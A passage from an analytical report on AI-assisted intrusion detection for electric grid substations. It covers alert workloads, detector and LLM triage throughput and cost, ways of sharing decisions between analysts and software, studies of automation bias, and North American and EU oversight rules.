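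Evidence from cybersecurity is weaker. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analyzed a large online hacking competition run by Carnegie Mellon University. Of the people who returned for a second competition before AI tools were widely available, 84 percent improved their percentile rank, compared with only 41 percent of those whose second competition came after 2023. Because percentiles are relative, people can get better and still fall behind a field that improves faster. The earlier group came only from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, and the organizers expanded the beginner track in 2022. Kearns and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause, and most of these competitors were learners rather than working analysts.

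There seem to be no direct measurements of skill loss among security analysts or grid operators. One analyst in Banstola and colleagues' study said of the assistant, called the Companion, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," and also said that handing over routine steps left more time to study each case in depth. An analyst could well get better at difficult cases while forgetting how to do routine work. The assistant was sometimes offline for maintenance, and a utility could use such periods to measure how well its staff work without it.

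## How much traffic people and machines can cover

Skilled analysts can only help with the alerts they have time to read. The share they can read depends on how many alerts the detectors raise and how long each one takes to review, and utilities publish very little about either.

*Neighborhood Keeper Program Review* (Hahn, Spirito and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the few public counts for the electricity sector, from a program in which utilities pool anonymized detections from Dragos sensors. A sample report for the sector listed a total of 6,264 detections, although its three categories add up to 8,265, and the period is unclear. Even if the report covered only a week, the stated total would average fewer than 900 detections a day across all the participating utilities. The supercomputing center discussed earlier received at least 24,000 network alerts a day. The two sources may count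 different things, but the gap suggests that figures from office networks are a poor guide to a utility's workload.

### One utility's workload

Large organizations are generally responsible for hundreds of substations and small ones for a few, according to the 2024 *Internal Network Security Monitoring Feasibility Study Report* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. If a utility had 200 digital substations, each with ten SV streams of 4,800 messages a second each, plus 50 GOOSE messages a second, every substation would produce about 4.15 billion messages a day, and the utility would produce 830 billion. Without the SV streams, the utility's daily total would be 864 million.

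Now assume that detectors and grouping software reduce all this to ten alerts per substation per day, or 2,000 in total. The utility has nine analysts, the same number as the supercomputing center. Yang and colleagues describe two to ten people as the most common size for such a team. If each analyst works 220 shifts a year and spends six hours of each shift on alerts, the team has about 32.5 hours a day for them. How far those hours go depends on how long an alert takes:

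| Time per alert | Where the figure comes from | Alerts handled per day | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Volunteers judging login alarms | 5,860 | All |
| 5 minutes | Analysts judging recorded cases | 390 | 20 percent |
| 10 minutes | State Grid's investigations with AI | 195 | 10 percent |
| 1 hour | State Grid's investigations before AI | 33 | 2 percent |

Whether there are too few people therefore depends on how much checking an alert needs. Nine people can glance at every alert but investigate very few. Because the team is spread over 24 hours, fewer than two people are on duty on average.

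A real attack makes the shortage worse. At the supercomputing center, 65 percent of successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate, and the investigations lasted 53 days on average. If one investigation occupied three of the utility's nine analysts, the other six, spending five minutes on each alert, could handle only 13 percent of the alerts.

Overloaded analysts take shortcuts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* lists blanket rules that suppress whole types of alert, skimming by severity, and relying too much on the severity scores that tools assign. All of these shortcuts help an attacker whose activity produces only low-severity alerts.

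US regulation will probably add to the monitoring workload. In June 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a standard for monitoring traffic inside important grid control networks and ordered that it be extended to systems that control or record access to those networks. FERC estimates in the Federal Register (2025) that about 400 organizations will face extra paperwork. Trade associations objected to the extension, citing limited staff and the risk of more false positives and alert fatigue. FERC replied that utilities could set alert thresholds and baselines so that only traffic with signs of malicious intent raises an alert. That would leave analysts fewer alerts to review, but a higher threshold also misses more attacks.

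### Detectors that read every message

Some detectors are fast enough to read all of this traffic. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that learns when each SV message should arrive and drops those that come at the wrong time. In tests conducted partly at Elia, Belgium's transmission grid operator, the filter handled more than 100,000 messages a second, above the standard's highest SV rate of 96,000, and added about 150 microseconds of delay.

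In normal operation, the filter wrongly dropped between 0.005 and 0.35 percent of messages. At 4,800 messages a second, the higher rate comes to about 1.45 million wrongly dropped messages a day from a single stream. No team could review that many decisions, but there is little reason to, because most of the messages had arrived more than 3 milliseconds late and the relay would have discarded them anyway.

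The same system also has a detector that raises an alert when someone intercepts and alters a stream. Its false alarm rate was below 0.15 percent in one test setup and below 0.01 percent in another. If it made one decision a second, it could raise up to about 130 false alerts per device per day at the first rate and 9 at the second. The assumption of ten alerts per substation is therefore optimistic unless software groups the alerts well.

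Other detectors are much slower. The last column below is simply the number of items that fit into a second if the detector handles them one at a time:

| Detector | Time per item | Items per second |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Moore) | 0.039 milliseconds | 25,600 |
| Written rules (*Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*) | 0.25 milliseconds | 4,000 |
| Recurrent autoencoder, GRU type (Moore) | 1.12 milliseconds | 890 |
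| Small transformer (Manzoor and colleagues) | 2.44 milliseconds | 410 |
| Random forest (Moore) | 21.8 milliseconds | 46 |
| LLM agents, AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 12.7 seconds | 0.08 |

The tests in this table used different hardware, so small gaps mean little. The rules ran on a modest computer with 4 GB of memory, while Moore used a gaming graphics card. Moore also warns that the software library probably makes the random forest look slower than it is.

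Moore, and Manzoor and colleagues, compare these times with the 3 or 4 milliseconds that the standard allows for a message. A detector that meets this limit can still fall behind if messages arrive faster than it can process them. The recurrent autoencoder can process 890 messages a second, so it easily keeps up with 50 GOOSE messages a second. But a device can send 250 a second during a fault, so four devices reacting to the same fault would exceed the autoencoder's capacity, and two would exceed the transformer's. Processing messages in batches would raise capacity but delay each message when the relays were most likely to be needed.

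### Language models on selected alerts

An LLM can't read every message at a reasonable price. AIDA, the design with a challenger and a judge described earlier, takes 12.7 seconds and costs about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1. Investigating every GOOSE message at the 200 substations this way would require about 127,000 simultaneous investigations and cost $94 million a day. Judging one message should take less work than investigating an alert, but even at a thousandth of the price, it would cost $94,000 a day.

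For 2,000 alerts, the same system would cost $218 a day, or about $80,000 a year, and one copy could process each day's alerts in seven hours. An LLM is affordable at that volume. At the supercomputing center's volume, it would cost between $2,600 and $14,600 a day, so an organization with that many alerts would want to filter them first.

*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) lists delay, cost and rules about where sensitive data may go as obstacles to using cloud-based LLMs for triage. It proposes training a model to reason in three to five short points, which cut the amount of text by 68 percent. Leaving out agents can save even more text. AIDA's first agent alone used 82 percent less text than the full system and, in Tsegai and colleagues' smaller test, missed no more attacks.

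AIDA could save analysts a lot of time. It wrongly escalated about 1.2 percent of harmless alerts. If nearly all of the utility's 2,000 daily alerts were harmless and the rate stayed the same, it would escalate about 24 of them a day. The nine analysts could then spend 80 minutes on each, or use part of that time to check a sample of the closed alerts. But AIDA's error rates come from a simulated office network, and nobody knows how they would change on substation alerts.

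Direct measurements of the time saved are weak. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an average triage time of 6 minutes with an LLM agent, compared with 7.5 minutes with fixed rules. The test used six synthetic alerts and simulated times, so the result can't support a staffing decision.

### A model of limited review

When people can review only some of the alerts, a utility has to decide what to do with the rest. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi modeled this problem mathematically in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (September 2026) and concluded that having people review every alert is not the best policy.

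The model has three detectors, one each for the network, individual computers and the industrial control system, and it sends an alert if any of them flags an event. Each detector flags 5 percent of harmless events, so together they flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. Their combined detection rate for attacks is 98.4 percent. These rates are illustrative assumptions.

Analysts review a share r of the alerts, chosen at random, and software acts on the rest without asking. Let P_D and P_F be the shares of attacks and harmless events that the detectors flag. Let d_H be the share of real attacks that an analyst confirms, and f_H the share of harmless alerts that the analyst wrongly confirms. After review, the detection and false alarm rates are

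D = P_D[r·d_H + (1 − r)]

F = P_F[r·f_H + (1 − r)].

Aljumaily and colleagues set d_H at 0.90 and f_H at 0.05, and assume that 2 percent of events are attacks. Among 1,000 events, 20 are then attacks, and the detectors raise about 160 alerts:

| Share reviewed | Detection | False alarms | Attacks caught, of 20 | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 | 19.7 | 140 |
| 25 percent | 0.959 | 0.109 | 19.2 | 107 |
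| All | 0.885 | 0.007 | 17.7 | 7 |

More review lowers detection because analysts dismiss a tenth of the real attacks they see, while the software acts on all of them. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review is between none and all.

Their formulas don't support that conclusion. If only detection matters, the best amount of review is none. But dropping review catches about two more attacks and causes about 133 more wrong actions, so if wrong actions matter too, dropping it is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than about 68 wrong actions. That depends on the action, since wrongly stopping an office program does far less harm than wrongly blocking a relay.

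With fixed costs, a middle level of review never has a lower total cost than both the lowest and highest levels. Both formulas are linear in r, so the total cost is too, and it is lowest at one end of the range. This still holds if analysts are paid a fixed amount per alert. Limited staff may force a utility to settle for a middle level, even though it isn't the optimum.

The figure of 68 also depends heavily on how common attacks are. Let M be the cost of a missed attack and W the cost of a wrong action. Dropping review pays if

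M/W > (false alerts / true alerts) × (1 − f_H) / (1 − d_H).

In the model, there are about seven false alerts for every true one, so the threshold is 7.1 × 9.5, or about 68. At the supercomputing center, about one alert in 10,000 related to a successful attack, so the threshold would be about 95,000. The case against full review is therefore much weaker where attacks are rare, if the utility has enough analysts to review every alert.

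### What happens to the alerts nobody reviews

The model also assumes that automatic action always stops the attack. Suppose instead that it works with probability a, while analysts who confirm an attack always find a response that works. The share of attacks stopped is then P_D[r·d_H + (1 − r)a], and full review stops more attacks than no review whenever a is below 0.90. If a is 0.80, the share stopped is 0.787 without review and 0.885 with full review. If the utility allows no automatic action, a is zero, and a team that reviews a quarter of the alerts stops 22 percent of attacks.

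Random selection is another unrealistic assumption. Detectors usually score their alerts, and analysts can start with the highest scores. Aljumaily and colleagues expect this to improve on their results, but in their own model it can do the opposite. To see why, suppose that the ten highest-scoring alerts of the 160 include eight attacks, the top 40 include 16, and the top 50 include 17. With perfect automatic action, the results are:

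| Policy | Alerts reviewed | Attacks caught, of 20 | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 160 | 17.7 | 7 |
| Review 40 at random, act on the rest | 40 | 19.2 | 107 |
| Review the top 40, act on the rest | 40 | 18.1 | 117 |
| Review 40 at random, close the rest | 40 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Review the top 40, close the rest | 40 | 14.4 | 1 |
| Act on the top 10, review the next 40, close the rest | 40 | 16.1 | 4 |

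If software acts on every alert that analysts don't review, reviewing the top 40 is worse on both counts than reviewing 40 at random. The software would have handled many of the top alerts correctly anyway, so the analysts mostly add their own mistakes there and have less time to stop wrong actions further down the list. If software instead closes the alerts that analysts don't review, reviewing the top 40 catches more than three times as many attacks as reviewing 40 at random.

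Under the last policy, analysts see only the alerts about which the software is least certain. This comes close to full review with a quarter of the work, which is a much better argument for partial review than the one Aljumaily and colleagues make. But the policy needs scores that rank alerts well. Where attacks are rare, even the ten highest-ranked alerts may all be harmless, so a utility should have people review them before anyone acts.

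Fatigue could also justify partial review. Aljumaily and colleagues hold analysts' accuracy constant but acknowledge that a heavy load might reduce it. If reviewing everything lowered d_H from 0.90 to 0.80, detection under full review would fall from 0.885 to 0.787, so a lighter load might be better. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* proposes measuring this decline over a shift, but the evidence it cites is mainly analysts' own impressions.

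### One mistake at every site

A program that works at one substation is easy to copy to 200, but the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose an intruder attacks 20 substations in the same way, and each site's detector has a 50 percent chance of missing the attack. The chance that all 20 miss it is about one in a million if the detectors fail independently, but still 50 percent if they are identical and receive the same messages. A set of mediocre but different detectors can therefore protect a utility better against a coordinated attack than many copies of a good one.

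NERC similarly warns that common hardware, software and network layouts may give sites the same weaknesses, and that large organizations attract attackers partly because their networks are more uniform. An intruder who finds a blind spot in one copy of a detector could likewise exploit it at other sites that use the same detector.

False alarms can spread in the same way. Suppose a relay maker's software update slightly changes the timing of GOOSE messages, and identical detectors flag all 50 devices at each of the 200 substations. At five minutes each, the resulting 10,000 alerts would take the nine analysts 26 days. An engineer who noticed the common cause could close them all at once. But NERC lists compromised firmware, the software built into devices, among its credible attack scenarios. If compromised firmware had caused the alerts, closing them together would hide the attack at every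 substation.

People's mistakes vary more than automated detectors' do, but utilities can't afford to have people watching every site. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, so 200 substations would need about 1,000. A central team is affordable but loses much of this variation. If one or two people handle the alerts from every substation on a night shift, a single misunderstanding can affect all the sites.

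Utilities can limit shared failures by installing an update at a few sites first, although this also delays useful fixes. They can also train a separate model for each site, as Gillioz and colleagues did for 33 power plants. Training a small neural network for a Swiss plant took about seven minutes on a laptop, so training 200 models would take about a day at that rate. Collecting clean data for each site and testing each model would take much longer.

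Separate models can still share inputs. Gillioz and colleagues' models use readings from other plants in the same country to check whether a plant's output is plausible. The researchers tested one type of model on the Swiss grid by falsifying readings at up to three other plants. On average, this barely affected detection. When they chose the most damaging combinations, large prediction errors became about 1.5 times as common with each extra plant, but stayed rare. An intruder would need to know the state of the grid well to find those combinations.

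Pooling detections from many utilities, as Neighborhood Keeper does, can reveal a campaign that looks like an isolated anomaly at each one. Hahn and colleagues recommend letting participants mark a shared detection as confirmed or as a false positive. This would save other utilities from repeating the investigation, but if they accepted the label without checking it, one analyst's mistake could spread as widely as a software error.

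## Whether a human supervisor catches the machine's mistakes

Utilities that use software to assess alerts usually keep a person to catch its errors. How many errors that person catches depends on when they get involved and what the software has already shown them.

### Six ways to share the decision

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a detector notices a remote-access gateway in a substation opening connections to six relays. The gateway normally exchanges messages only with the control center. The detector puts the chance of an attack at 70 percent, and the obvious response is to refuse the gateway any new connections. This alert would fare differently under six arrangements:

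| Arrangement | What happens to the alert | How a mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Nothing changes until the analyst on duty agrees to the block | The analyst is busy for 40 minutes, and the gateway stays connected |
| Veto window | The software will block the gateway at 2:15 unless the analyst objects | Nobody reads the notice in time |
| Action, then review | The software blocks the gateway at 2:10, and an analyst checks the block within the hour | A wrong block lasts until the review |
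| Escalation when unsure | The software acts alone above 95 percent and closes alerts below 5 percent, so this one goes to an analyst | The software gives a real attack a score of 3 percent |
| Random audit | A triage program closes the alert because a work order mentions the gateway, and an analyst later checks 5 percent of all closed alerts | The sample has only a 1 in 20 chance of including this one |
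| Reversion to non-AI operation | The detector has behaved oddly since an update, so the shift supervisor turns it off, and a fixed rule about the gateway raises the alarm instead | Nobody notices that the detector is failing |

A veto window can provide much less supervision than it appears to. If the analyst looks at the queue every ten minutes, a five-minute window will expire before they see half of the notices. The software's log should therefore record whether anyone opened the notice, since the lack of a veto could mean either that the analyst agreed or that nobody saw it.

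Utilities can combine these arrangements. A utility might let software block the gateway at once, have an analyst review the block within the hour, and audit a sample of closed alerts every day. CISA and its partners recommend reverting to work without the AI as a fallback, but this works only if staff can still do the job that way.

### Levels of automation

Engineers often describe such arrangements with a ten-level scale from *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores people.

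Approval, the veto window and action followed by review are levels 5, 6 and 7 respectively. A protective relay is also at level 7. Escalation has no fixed level because how much the software does alone depends on its confidence in each alert. State Grid's automatic firewall rules could be anywhere from level 5 to level 7 or higher, depending on whether anyone approves them.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A utility could automate the first two almost completely while keeping the choice of action at level 4 or 5. They favored caution about automating high-risk decisions, except where a person has no time to respond. That exception covers trip messages but probably not the gateway alert.

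### When to hand an alert to a person

A utility that uses escalation needs a rule for choosing which alerts go to analysts. As before, p is the probability of an attack, M the cost of missing one and W the cost of a wrong action. If the software decides alone, closing the alert has an expected cost of pM and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Suppose an analyst misses a share m of attacks, wrongly confirms a share h of harmless alerts, and costs c in time and delay. The software should defer to the analyst when

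c + pmM + (1 − p)hW < min(pM, (1 − p)W).

Moosmann and colleagues' small study gives error rates of 17 percent for m and 10 percent for h. This example uses those rates and assumes that c is 0.1 and that, for refusing new connections, M is 10 and W is 1. The software should then close alerts when the probability of an attack is below about 2 percent, send those between 2 and 31 percent to an analyst, and act alone above that. At 70 percent, it should block the gateway without an analyst's approval.

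Suppose the costs are reversed for dropping a relay's messages, with M at 1 and W at 10. Alerts scored between about 60 and 97 percent should now go to an analyst, so an alert with the same 70 percent score needs a person. The alerts that deserve a person's attention are therefore those near the point where acting and closing the alert cost the same. That point depends on the action and isn't necessarily near 50 percent.

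The rule depends on calibrated scores, meaning that about 70 percent of the alerts scored at 70 percent turn out to be attacks. Utilities see too few attacks to check this well. LLMs can also state a confidence, but it may be a poor guide to whether they are right. Kong and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's stated confidence for each Modbus message but did not calibrate it or use it to choose the label.

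The analyst's error rates are just as hard to know. They have to be measured while analysts see what the software normally shows them, because its verdict can change their judgment.

### Attacks that never reach the reviewer

An analyst who sees only alerts can remove false alarms but can't catch an attack the detector didn't flag. If a detector flags 90 of 100 attacks and the analyst confirms 83 percent of those, the utility catches about 75. Even a perfect analyst would catch only 90, and adding reviewers, training them better or giving them more time doesn't raise that limit.

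Audits can catch attacks that the detector flagged but a triage program closed, provided the auditor recognizes them. They work best against intruders who trigger many alerts. If auditors review a random 5 percent of closed alerts, an intrusion that produced one closed alert has a 5 percent chance of appearing in the sample, while one that produced 14 has a 51 percent chance.

Events that never raised an alert are harder to audit. In the earlier example, a network carries 4.32 million messages a day, four of them from an attacker. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including any of the four.

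Threat hunting is more practical. An analyst starts with a guess about what an intruder might do and searches the records for it, whether or not a detector raised an alert. By checking each month who had read the account database, an analyst at the larger Polish plant could have discovered the July copying long before the December attack. The search has to use the original records, because records the detector had already filtered would have the same gaps as its alerts.

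### What a verdict on the screen does to an analyst

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, disuse, in which people ignore a useful aid, often after too many false alarms.

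In the most informative security experiment, Microsoft tested its own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups. Of these, 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short reasons, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Each analyst judged 25 emails and earned more for being fast and accurate.

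The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two errors in each analyst's queue: a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict, and a malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and a plausible reason for it. The analysts who saw the verdicts knew that "malicious" was right about 80 percent of the time and "harmless" about 95 percent.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' answer | With verdicts | Without AI |
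|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Malicious | 88 percent | 82 percent |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Malicious | 54 percent | 48 percent |
| Harmless, agent right | Harmless | 86 percent | 65 percent |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Harmless | 46 percent | 17 percent |

The agent's most damaging mistake was labeling malicious emails harmless. Analysts missed 46 percent of these emails, compared with 17 percent without AI. But the "harmless" labels also prevented many false alarms. When the agent correctly labeled an email harmless, analysts wrongly flagged it 14 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent without AI.

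The standard measure d′ separates the ability to tell two things apart from a leaning towards one answer. It is the z-score of the rate at which analysts flagged malicious emails minus the z-score of the rate at which they flagged harmless ones. Here it was about 1.2 with the agent and 1.3 without. The analysts were therefore about as good at recognizing malicious emails with the agent as without it, and the main difference was that they were more inclined to answer "harmless" with it.

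False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts didn't accept them without scrutiny, noting that the analysts spent 53 percent more time on malicious emails than the group without AI. However, each analyst saw only one such error, and the 6-point difference is compatible with anything from a 13-point improvement to a 25-point deterioration. Analysts also confirmed about half of these false alarms.

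Microsoft's product normally closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to anyone. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway, but the trial's results suggest that the choice is less obvious. If the agent missed 20 percent of malicious emails, analysts who reviewed only the flagged emails would catch about 70 percent of all malicious ones, while those who reviewed everything would catch about 81 percent. If they judged the "harmless" emails without seeing the agent's verdict, as the group without AI did, they would catch about 87 percent.

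Those extra catches have drawbacks. Reviewing the emails marked harmless took nearly three quarters of the analysts' time, and hiding the verdict would bring back many false alarms. For phishing, these drawbacks may outweigh the benefit, but a utility with few alerts and much more to lose could reasonably accept them, at least for a sample of closed alerts.

### Who resists wrong advice

Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. The four studies without it all tested experts on tasks that fit their work, whereas five of the nine that found it used paid online volunteers with no stake or expertise in the task. The survey suggests that many volunteers had no reason to check the AI's answer properly.

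Training or selection may also affect whether people catch a machine's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task with an AI aid. When the aid was wrong on an easy case, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 61 percent lower than the public's, after adjusting for age, trust in AI and several other differences.

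Expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled by a machine. Microsoft's participants were misled even though they were professionals doing a familiar kind of task for performance pay. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above 25 percent, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answers in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

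The study reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. But the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right, so people must have given in to wrong advice at a higher rate. Time pressure did not change the reported rate but made the resulting errors larger. This effect would be a concern in a control room during an attack, although no one seems to have run a comparable test there.

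### Whether explanations help people say no

Explanations, the usual remedy for opaque AI, can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on the AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a supervisor at a desk can check "Work order 418 lists a test on this relay at 2:00" in a few seconds, but would find it hard to check "This relay has a failing clock."

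Two groups have added explanations to detectors for industrial equipment without testing whether the explanations help operators make better decisions. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* describes a University of Bristol system that identifies the sensors or valves behind each anomaly at a water-treatment testbed. Outside experts quoted in the article expect this to help operators. Kong and colleagues' tests, described earlier, involved only the model and no operators.

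Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, did test people. Twelve analysts and twelve students with a security background each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation:

| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Changed their first judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bars and shading | 65 percent | 18.4 seconds | 12 percent |
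| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71 percent | 16.7 seconds | 18 percent |
| "What if" panel showing what would change the verdict | 78 percent | 21.2 seconds | 19 percent |
| Confidence bar with reasons on request | 82 percent | 19.1 seconds | 23 percent |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The "what if" panel took the most mental effort and prompted people to examine the AI's logic. Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, treats the changed judgments in the last row as justified, but the measure counts any change, right or wrong. Everyone saw an AI recommendation with some kind of explanation, and there are no separate results for wrong recommendations. The study therefore allows a comparison of explanation styles, but it can't show whether any of them helped people reject bad advice.

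An assistant can also show analysts evidence without giving a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that selects the information most relevant to an alert. The team trained it with simulated analysts and then tested it on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Their accuracy rose from 65.4 percent with all the information to 86.5 percent with the assistant's selection. The paper reports this gain as "21.1%", but it is 21.1 percentage points, or 32 percent in relative terms. Time per alert fell by 24 percent, from 187 to 142 seconds.

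Each person judged only four alerts in each condition, so the gain amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52. Seven of the 11 came from one difficult type of alert, in which the software tended to raise a false alarm. When participants could add other information to the assistant's selection, accuracy fell back to 65.4 percent. They always did that part last, so fatigue may have contributed. ContextBuddy gave no recommendation, so the result is weak evidence of how well people resist wrong advice. It suggests that beginners can do better with less information if the software leaves out the right things.

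*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) used a simulation, with no real analysts, to study how tools should display confidence. The simulation assumed that people who see raw confidence scores escalate only alerts above 0.7. Under the proposed display, people would see calibrated scores and follow a recommendation to escalate anything above 1/11, the threshold when a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

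With one of their two detectors, a random forest, missed attacks fell from 27,509 to 77, while false alarms rose from 7,681 to 18,007. Most of this change presumably comes from the much lower threshold rather than the display. Raw scores weren't always harmful in the simulation, since the random forest's total cost was slightly lower with them than with no scores. The proposed display also includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those between 0.45 and 0.55, even if they fall below the threshold. That rule can never apply, because all of those alerts are far above the threshold of 1/11. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a study with 40 people, which would be a real test of the display.

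None of these experiments shows that explanations help analysts reject wrong security advice. Microsoft's trial comes closest to testing this, because its planted errors came with reasons, and analysts still accepted false reassurance. The trial can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict, so the reasons may have helped a little, done nothing or made matters worse.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance, though Singh and colleagues warn that delaying advice can lead experienced analysts to ignore good recommendations. A utility could use this method for audits, where there is time. The auditor would review the original evidence and record a verdict before seeing the software's result.

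### What the rules require of a person

North American rules require monitoring but don't require a person to approve each decision. According to a FERC filing, the monitoring standard, CIP-015-1, covers high-impact grid control systems but only those medium-impact systems that have routable connections to the outside.

Under CIP-015-1, a utility must collect data on traffic inside its protected networks, detect anomalous activity, and evaluate that activity to decide what to do next. The standard doesn't specify whether a person or a program does the evaluating. It requires utilities to keep data about the anomalies they find, but not about the rest of their traffic, so a utility that wants to look for attacks its detector missed would have to keep more data than the standard requires.

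CIP-015-1 took effect on September 2, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). But under the standard's original schedule, control centers had until October 2028 to comply, and other covered sites had until October 2030.

On August 10, 2026, FERC approved CIP-015-2, the extension to access-control systems that it had ordered, as Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reports.

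The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every action of a grid detector, so giving someone time to veto an action, or having them review it later, could be enough if they can intervene in practice.

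These duties don't yet apply to grid systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and left both articles unchanged. But it moved the start date for critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026).

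Many grid detectors will probably never have to meet the oversight duty. In critical infrastructure, the high-risk class covers "safety components", and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity. The draft also limits the class to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical. The draft isn't binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

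The boundary of the high-risk class is hard to apply to a substation. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft's examples, the class excludes cybersecurity monitoring of energy grid networks but includes detecting anomalies in data to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. A program that looks for impossible power flows could do both jobs with the same calculation, so its classification would depend on the purpose its provider gives it.

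A detector that blocks relay messages is the hardest case. Its purpose may be purely cybersecurity, and the draft excludes even a decoy system that neutralizes threats in real time. But the July amendment, which came after the draft, also counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Wrongly blocking a trip message could create that danger. A utility that buys such a detector would be wise to plan for the oversight duty, even if the seller calls it a cybersecurity tool.
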